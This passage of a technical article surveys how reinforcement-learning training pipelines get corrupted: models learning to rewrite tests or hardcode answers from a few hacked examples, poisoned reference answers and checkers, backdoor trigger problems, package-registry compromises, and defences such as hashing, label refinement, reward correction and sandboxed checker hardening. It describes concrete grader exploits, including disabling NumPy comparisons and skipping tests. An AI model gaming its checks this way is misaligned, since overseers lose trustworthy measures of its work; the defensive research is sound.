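| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned to hack | Not included |

Imitation alone had little visible effect, and all six models began GRPO with hacking rates near zero. In the two that hacked heavily, hacking became established within about 100 steps, and their ability to solve the puzzles declined. Someone who tested the models between imitation and GRPO would probably have missed the problem.

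The few hacks in the data clearly caused Qwen2.5-7B to hack. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The examples also seem to have taught a particular method. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without examples, changed the target.

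The researchers then built sets of 2,000 responses in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models trained on the higher shares began hacking earlier. Llama-3.2-3B had hacked in under 20% of its responses after the original training, but reached about 80% with each of the new sets. The 5% set contained 100 hacks, fewer than the original data. This suggests that dilution had protected Llama, unlike in the trigger attack. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the original set was also much larger, and within the new sets the number of hacks rose with their share.

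The cheating partly carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, a language-model judge looked for cheating among the solutions that passed the visible tests. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. The model now cheated differently, by writing the answers to visible tests into its code. On harder problems from LeetCode, the rate reached 14%.

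This kind of spread is probably severe only if the next training environment rewards the inherited habit. Here the model could also rewrite the test during GRPO. If the software had ignored such edits, they would not have increased the model's reward. It is also unclear whether stronger models would pick up the habit as easily, since the largest ones tested had only eight billion parameters.

Faulty checks have already let errors into released training data. For example, Rajan found wrong patches in the records of coding agents, and Zhu and Kang found correct answers in a set that was supposed to contain wrong ones.

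Ordinary backdoors don't spread as well through model responses. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned models and then collected their answers to ordinary questions. Less than 0.1% of the answers contained the planted content, because hardly any of the questions touched on the poisoned topic. Poisoning the first model more heavily wouldn't help the attacker, since the developer of the next model chooses the questions. But when Liang and colleagues hid the planted text inside ordinary training examples, it also appeared in answers to unrelated questions, and the next model was poisoned about as badly as the first.

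A habit that a faulty checker rewards can appear on ordinary questions. A model that has learned to invent program output may do so on almost any arithmetic problem, and a second developer who filtered its responses with the same checker would keep the ones with invented output. A sound checker would discard most of those because their answers are wrong.

### Evaluation with the same checker

Egashira and colleagues could see their models collapse only because they also scored the responses with the original checker. A developer with only the altered checker would have seen high scores. At the peak of hacking in *Countdown-Code*, at least 80% of responses passed the test without solving the puzzle, so anyone using that test to evaluate the model would have counted them all as successes.

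Shared reference answers can hide damage too. Suppose someone had altered an answer in Omni-MATH before it was copied into DeepScaleR. A model trained on DeepScaleR might learn the false answer, and Omni-MATH would mark it correct. A sound checker wouldn't help, since it would compare the response with the same false reference.

Even without tampering, a model's score can partly reflect how well it has adapted to its checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, models have learned to add a boxed answer to satisfy Math-Verify, and the same training method has received different scores in papers that used different graders. A misleading score could also help a corrupted component spread, because developers choose datasets and checkers partly based on published results.

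A different checker would expose many of these problems, but not a backdoor, because an ordinary benchmark doesn't contain the trigger.

### What limits the spread?

Some teams pin an older, unaltered release of a checker, so how many teams get an altered version depends partly on how long it remains the latest release. Using private problems keeps altered public answers out of training, but it doesn't protect a developer who scores the model's answers with an altered public checker.

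Rechecking the reference answers can remove some corrupted entries. Dropping the problems that a model never solves misses the more harmful false answers, which are the ones the model sometimes gives. A better check would compare each reference answer with one from an independent source.

Running the same checker on more responses to a problem adds less information than one might expect. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within groups of eight responses to the same problem, though differences in difficulty between problems may explain some of it. By a standard formula for correlated samples, eight verdicts with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

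Other language models aren't fully independent checks either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. They gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one large collection of results and 60% on another, both about twice the baseline rate or more. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or architecture, and when they were more accurate. Two strong models could therefore approve the same false reference, particularly if the attacker chose a common mistake.

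Differences between model families also limit the spread, but no family resists every kind of corruption. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn from the hacks that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned from. But when Rahman and colleagues corrupted reference answers in maths and science, Llama models got worse at lower levels of corruption than Qwen models did. There is little evidence on other families. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

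A faulty rule can't reinforce a pattern that a model never produces, but the model can start producing it when a developer trains it on someone else's responses. Qwen2.5-7B didn't learn to rewrite the test from GRPO alone, but it did after training on fewer than 200 examples.

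## Which defences catch corruption, and what do they miss?

A team that downloads DAPO-Math-17k can make sure it later trains on the same file by recording the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, and comparing it with the hash of any later copy. Changing one stored answer from 12 to 14 would change the hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to make an altered file that matches the original hash. But if the answer was already 14 when the team first downloaded the file, the hashes will still match. Most of the protections that software developers already use can likewise show that a file hasn't changed since someone chose it, but not that its contents were right.

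### Files and code

Pinning a version number gives less protection than recording a hash. PyPI doesn't let anyone overwrite a published file, but until July 2026 a maintainer could add a new file to an old release, such as a build for another operating system. Someone with a stolen publishing token could therefore put altered code into a version that teams had pinned months earlier. According to *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*, the index introduced the 14-day limit after attackers compromised two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx.

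Many developers don't pin their dependencies. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, reported 119,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM before PyPI quarantined it, and estimated that 40–50% of installs were unpinned. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI closed 92% of more than 2,000 malware reports within a day in 2025. But people usually report code that steals passwords or damages files, so an extra rule in an answer checker, which does neither, may go unreported.

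A signature can show where a file came from. In November 2024, PyPI (2024) announced support for signed attestations, which link a package to the exact source code used to build it (Willison, *PyPI now supports digital attestations*). They work with Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts a release from a named automated build instead of relying on a stored password. Trail of Bits, a security company that helped design the system, says in *Attestations* (2024) that most projects already using Trusted Publishing would not have to change anything.

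If someone uploaded an altered Math-Verify from their own laptop, the attestation would be missing or name the wrong source. A team could notice this when updating its lock file, which lists the exact packages a project uses. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* advises treating the sudden disappearance of attestation details from a lock file as a sign that something bad has probably happened.

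Attestations don't help much if the attacker gets into the build process. Ultralytics, a project that makes image-recognition software, was using Trusted Publishing and attestations when attackers compromised it. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the records helped responders work out what had happened but didn't stop the bad release.

Hugging Face gives every version of a dataset its own commit hash, which developers can use to request that version. A branch name such as "main" is less safe because it points to the newest version. RedDotRocket's *Silent Injection* offers a tool that finds code that loads Hugging Face files without pinning a version. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes a "Verified" badge for signed edits, permissions that limit what each member of an organisation can change, and automatic scans of every repository.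 Hugging Face's current *Hub documentation* also lists trusted publishers.

Hugging Face has also removed one way for a dataset to run code. Its loading library used to execute scripts supplied with datasets, and trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* reports that researchers who monitored more than 176,000 datasets found nine malicious scripts. Version 4.0.0 of the library dropped support for dataset scripts in July 2025. The change doesn't protect people who download training environments, which contain code by design. Malware scanners also wouldn't flag a wrong reference answer, such as an incorrect area for a rectangle.

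Reviewing changes can catch some of what these tools miss. A reviewer can read an edit to a checker, and can also run the old and new versions on the same saved responses and look at the verdicts that changed. This would expose a new rule that accepts any response containing "python", but only if the saved responses include wrong ones with that word. Using responses from several models, including some from late in training, would give the reviewer a better chance of catching a bad edit.

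### Solving the problems again

Checking a reference answer requires solving the problem again. A team could give the question to strong models from different developers, compare their answers with the reference, and have a person examine each mismatch. The team should probably hide the reference answer from the models, because a model shown the answer 14 may interpret the question in a way that makes 14 correct.

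Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro in a similar way to clean their set of wrong answers, but its mistakes mattered less there. They were removing correct answers, so a mistake would at worst lose them a usable problem. If a developer replaces references with a model's answers, the same mistake creates a new wrong reference, so deleting doubtful problems is safer. Zhu and Kang found no errors in their last sample of judgements, and calculated from it that the true error rate was at most 3%, with 95% confidence. In a set the size of DAPO, 3% would still be about 500 problems.

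People can do the work instead, but this costs more. Zhu and Kang had to settle only two disagreements when they corrected their database questions by hand. Training on the corrected questions also produced better models, which makes correction by hand the best-supported defence against plausible wrong answers.

Adding more solvers helps less than one might hope, because strong models tend to share the common mistakes that an attacker would choose.

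### Filtering by success rate

Many teams use a filter that takes fewer resources. Before training, they run the policy on each problem several times and discard the problems it never solves. The table shows this filter applied to the rectangle problem, which the policy answered with 12 six times and 14 twice.

| Stored reference | Apparent success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12, the correct answer | 75% | Kept |
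| 14, a mistake the policy makes | 25% | Kept, as a fairly hard problem |
| 20, which the policy never gives | 0% | Discarded |

A filter that drops problems with a low apparent success rate removes false references that the policy never matches, which would have had no effect on training. It misses false references that match the policy's own mistakes, and training on those reinforces the mistakes. A stricter threshold can make this worse. If the policy makes the same mistake on a problem 60% of the time, a false reference that matches the mistake has an apparent success rate of 60%, while the true answer can't have more than 40%. A 50% minimum would therefore keep the problem with the false reference but drop it with the true one.

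Zhu and Kang tested two training methods that discard any group of responses that all earn the same reward. With half of the references replaced by the model's own mistakes, neither method beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark. Yang and colleagues tried keeping the problems with the smallest training loss, a standard way to avoid mislabelled examples in other kinds of machine learning. With half of the labels wrong and active, the model's average on six maths tests fell from 35.5% to 18.1%, while keeping problems at random gave 34.8%. In RLVR, a problem often has a small loss only because every response was right or every response was wrong, which makes it uninformative.

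The filter might work better against trigger problems. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Qwen2.5-7B rarely complied with triggered requests before its poisoned training, so most poisoned items would probably have an apparent success rate of zero. But an attacker could choose items the model already answers sometimes.

Two simpler defences, reading the questions and filtering them for harmful content, would be little help against a trigger with harmless wording.

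### Comparing checkers

A team can guard against an altered checker by scoring the same responses with a second checker. Xin's *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* compared four rule-based checkers on 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model. Swapping one checker for another changed the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83% of groups. Because unaltered checkers disagreed so little, one altered to accept fake program output would probably stand out once the policy began producing such output.

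The second checker would have to review accepted answers as well as rejected ones, which INTELLECT-3's did not. It would also have to be sound and should not depend on the same altered package. Finding the fault doesn't repair the model. Egashira and colleagues had to use a correct checker on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

Two checkers can also agree and both be wrong. People labelled 5,556 of the Qwen responses by hand, in a sample chosen partly for disagreements between the checkers. An exact text match gave the right verdict on 75.9% of them, and a looser text match on 89.5%. No checker was best for every form of answer. One that compares numbers was right about every answer with a unit but only 75.0% of answers ending in a full stop, compared with 86.7% for the checker model CompassVerifier-3B. Comparing checkers also won't reveal a wrong reference answer, because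 if the stored reference is 14, every sound checker will accept 14.

### Online Label Refinement

Yang and colleagues designed Online Label Refinement, which replaces suspicious reference answers during training. It relies on the early rise in accuracy they had observed on mislabelled problems.

1. On each pass through the data, the policy answers every problem several times. The software records the most common answer and its share of the responses.
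2. For the first few passes, training uses the stored references as usual.
3. After that, the software fits a straight line to the recorded shares. The line must rise by more than a set amount per pass, and 0.05 worked best in most settings.
4. The current most common answer must also be the one that has come first most often in earlier passes.
5. If both conditions hold, this answer becomes the reference for calculating rewards. Otherwise the stored reference stays in use.

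Suppose the stored answer for the rectangle's area is 14, and over five passes the policy answers 12 in 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 of its eight responses. The line fitted to the share of responses answering 12 rises by 0.0875 per pass, and 12 has been the most common answer throughout, so 12 replaces 14 and responses of 12 earn the reward from then on.

The table gives average scores on the six maths tests in Yang and colleagues' 800-problem experiments, where the untrained model scored 24.8%.

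| Wrong labels | Inactive: ordinary GRPO | Inactive: with refinement | Active: ordinary GRPO | Active: with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Refinement helped in every row, but the gains with active labels are uneven (5.8 points at 10%, 1.7 at 30% and 6.4 at 50%), so chance probably affected some of them. With 4,000 problems and half of the labels wrong, the model gained 3.6 points when the labels were active and 5.6 when they were inactive. When half of the labels were wrong and active, more than 90% of the answers the method selected were correct, and dropping either of its two conditions lowered that figure by about 20 points.

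A team that distrusts its references could ignore them and reward whichever of the model's own answers is most common. A model trained this way scored 36.9% on the maths tests, less than refinement achieved with half of the labels wrong. But on three tests outside mathematics it scored 57.7%, against 53.9% for refinement with active wrong labels. Voting alone may also fail in longer training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which every reward based only on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

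An attacker could defeat the refinement method by choosing problems where the policy already tends to give the false answer. The method's mathematical justification assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the false reference. That is true in the rectangle example, where the policy answers 12 more often than 14. If the policy usually answers 14, the vote matches the altered reference, and training makes 14 even more common.

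The active labels in this experiment may also have been easier to overcome than false answers stored in a poisoned file. Yang and colleagues created the labels during training from the model's current mistakes, so the false answer to a problem could change from one pass to the next. A stored answer would stay the same, and the model would be rewarded every time it gave that answer.

### Correcting for known error rates

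Other methods leave the references alone and adjust the rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, start from the false-positive rate *a* and the false-negative rate *b*, and replace each reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one gets about −0.14. A correct response has an 80% chance of acceptance, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. The average for a wrong response is 0. The corrected rewards therefore have the same averages as rewards from an error-free checker.

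Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction when it calculates the advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this either by using a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or by replacing the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. In the Dr. GRPO version, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*, where *J* is 1 − *a* − *b* as before. This makes up for the weaker signal but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

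In one test with simulated errors, *a* was 0.3 and *b* was 0.4. The correction raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH from 24.87% to 31.58%, still far below the 52.24% it reached with perfect rewards. The researchers also tested real reward models, whose error rates they estimated from a fifth of the training data. The biggest gain in these tests was Llama-3.2-1B's improvement from 52.52% to 59.21% on GSM8K, with a reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct answers.

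With milder simulated errors, the same Llama model scored 71.04% with the correction but 65.69% with perfect rewards, so the correction must have done more than undo the errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that it also helps the model generalise. Another possible reason is that the correction makes the advantages larger, which gives them more weight against the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

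Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a similar "backward" correction and a "forward" one that needs only the false-negative rate. One way to see how that is possible is to give accepted responses a weight of *b* and rejected ones a weight of *b* − 1. The average weight of a correct response is then

$$(1-b)\,b + b\,(b-1) = 0$$

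and the average weight of a wrong response is

$$a\,b + (1-a)(b-1) = -(1-a-b) = -J$$

Training discourages wrong responses relative to correct ones whenever *J* is positive, and the weights can be set without knowing *a*. Cai and colleagues estimate *b* during training by having a small language model recheck some rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected certain answer formats, but that gains with real checkers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

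### When the errors aren't independent

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether a response is correct. But real checkers reject some forms of answer much more than others, and responses to the same problem tend to share a form. In the Qwen groups, the correlation between errors was 0.53 overall, but about zero for answers with written units and 0.69 for answers containing square roots. If the checker misjudges one answer containing a square root, it will probably misjudge others in the same group.

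That doesn't quite disprove the assumption. Suppose a checker's only fault is that it rejects a tenth of correct answers at random. It could wrongly reject any of the eight correct responses to an easy problem, but it can't make this error on a problem the policy never solves. Errors would cluster in the easy groups even though each one was independent. Xin didn't separate this effect from the effect of answer form.

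Sampling more responses doesn't seem to make up for a faulty checker either, although *Rate or Fate?* predicted that checker errors would only slow learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models with simulated checker errors and found that the gap in accuracy persisted even with many more responses per problem.

The corrections fail more clearly on wrong references that match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on a dataset with half its references wrong in this way. Even with the true error rates, it did only about as well as ordinary GRPO. Models trained with the forward correction on the original database questions were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on the corrected questions.

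The sign of *J* helps explain this. *J* can be positive when averaged over the dataset, so the backward correction strengthens every advantage. But *J* is negative on a problem whose false reference matches the policy's mistake, and there the correction strengthens the push toward that mistake. A developer could reverse the push only by knowing which references were false, and it would then be easier to fix them. The correction also can't help when a random reference matches no response, because the rewards are all equal both before and after correction.

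### Moving the checker out of reach

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for signs of cheating inside Phi-4-mini in the experiment where it learned to overwrite its grader. They compared the model's internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed in whether someone took a shortcut, then reduced the reward for attempts that scored high on the resulting measure. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rate of cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Wu and Tang note that stopping a model from editing the tests is generally simpler.

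In October 2026, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues automated that approach in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They had previously asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, and the models succeeded on 409 (22%) without seeing the checkers' code.

One defence first runs a task's reference solution and records which files it changes. It then puts the checker in a fresh sandbox and copies in only the model's versions of those files for grading. This stops the model from editing the checker directly, but the model can still submit a file that tricks the checker.

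Next, an attacking model that can read the checker's code tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model changes the checker or allows fewer files into its sandbox. The software accepts a repair only after a review, a replay of known honest solutions, and a new attempt by a model that hasn't seen the reference solution. The attacker then tries again on the repaired version.

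In one task based on Astropy, the separated checker still received the whole project folder, so a submission could replace the real tests. The first repair allowed only one file through. The attacker then disabled a comparison function in NumPy, a mathematics package the checker used. After another repair, it overwrote the new comparison function, and later it skipped tests and ended the program early. By the end, Claude Opus 5 failed in all three of its attempts to cheat. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version repaired only once, based on attacks collected in advance.

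The table shows how often Opus 5's attempts to cheat succeeded. The models that made the repairs, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, were weaker than Opus 5.

| Tasks and what the attacker knew | Original | Separate sandbox | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Terminal-Bench, the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
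| KernelBench, no hints | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| KernelBench, the checker's code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| SETA, no hints | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA, the checker's code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

The separate sandbox stopped most known exploits but did little against an attacker who could read the checker. Anyone can read a shared public checker, so the rows for that kind of attacker matter most here. A model in training doesn't normally see the checker's code, but it gets many more attempts than Opus 5 had.

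Honest solutions mostly still passed after the repairs. Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts at Terminal-Bench fell from 93.1% to 91.2%. Without the checks on repairs, it fell to 71.2%, because the repairing model blocked honest solutions along with the exploits.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for language-model judges. Researchers collected the meaningless responses that a judge wrongly accepted and trained it to reject them. This retraining prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused during reinforcement learning. A new search still found responses that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

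Isolation protects the checker from the model being trained, but not from the checker's maintainer. A checker that someone altered before the team downloaded it will give the same false verdicts inside a sandbox. The attack-and-repair loop could in principle find a planted flaw, since it doesn't depend on how the flaw got there. But it looks for ways to cheat the checker, so it might not reveal that a security test is missing. Zeng and colleagues worked with flaws that nobody had planted, and they haven't yet used the repaired checkers to train a model.

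### Coverage by type of corruption

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each using one task or a few models. In the table below, "tested" means the defence exposed or reduced this kind of error in an experiment, though usually in part. The errors in these experiments were accidental or simulated. "Ineffective" includes defences that never examine the corrupted part.

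| Defence | Random wrong answers | Plausible wrong answers | Altered checker | Weak tests | Trigger problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures, for changes made after a good copy | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested |
| Solving the problems again | Plausible but untested | Tested | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
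| Filtering by success rate | Plausible but untested | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective | Plausible but untested |
| Screening the questions | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective | Plausible but untested |
| A second checker or stronger test suite | Ineffective | Ineffective | Tested | Tested | Ineffective |
| Online Label Refinement | Tested | Tested | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
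| Correcting for error rates | Ineffective | Ineffective | Tested for random and format errors only | Plausible but untested | Ineffective |
| Separate sandbox with attack and repair | Ineffective | Ineffective | Plausible but untested | Tested | Ineffective |
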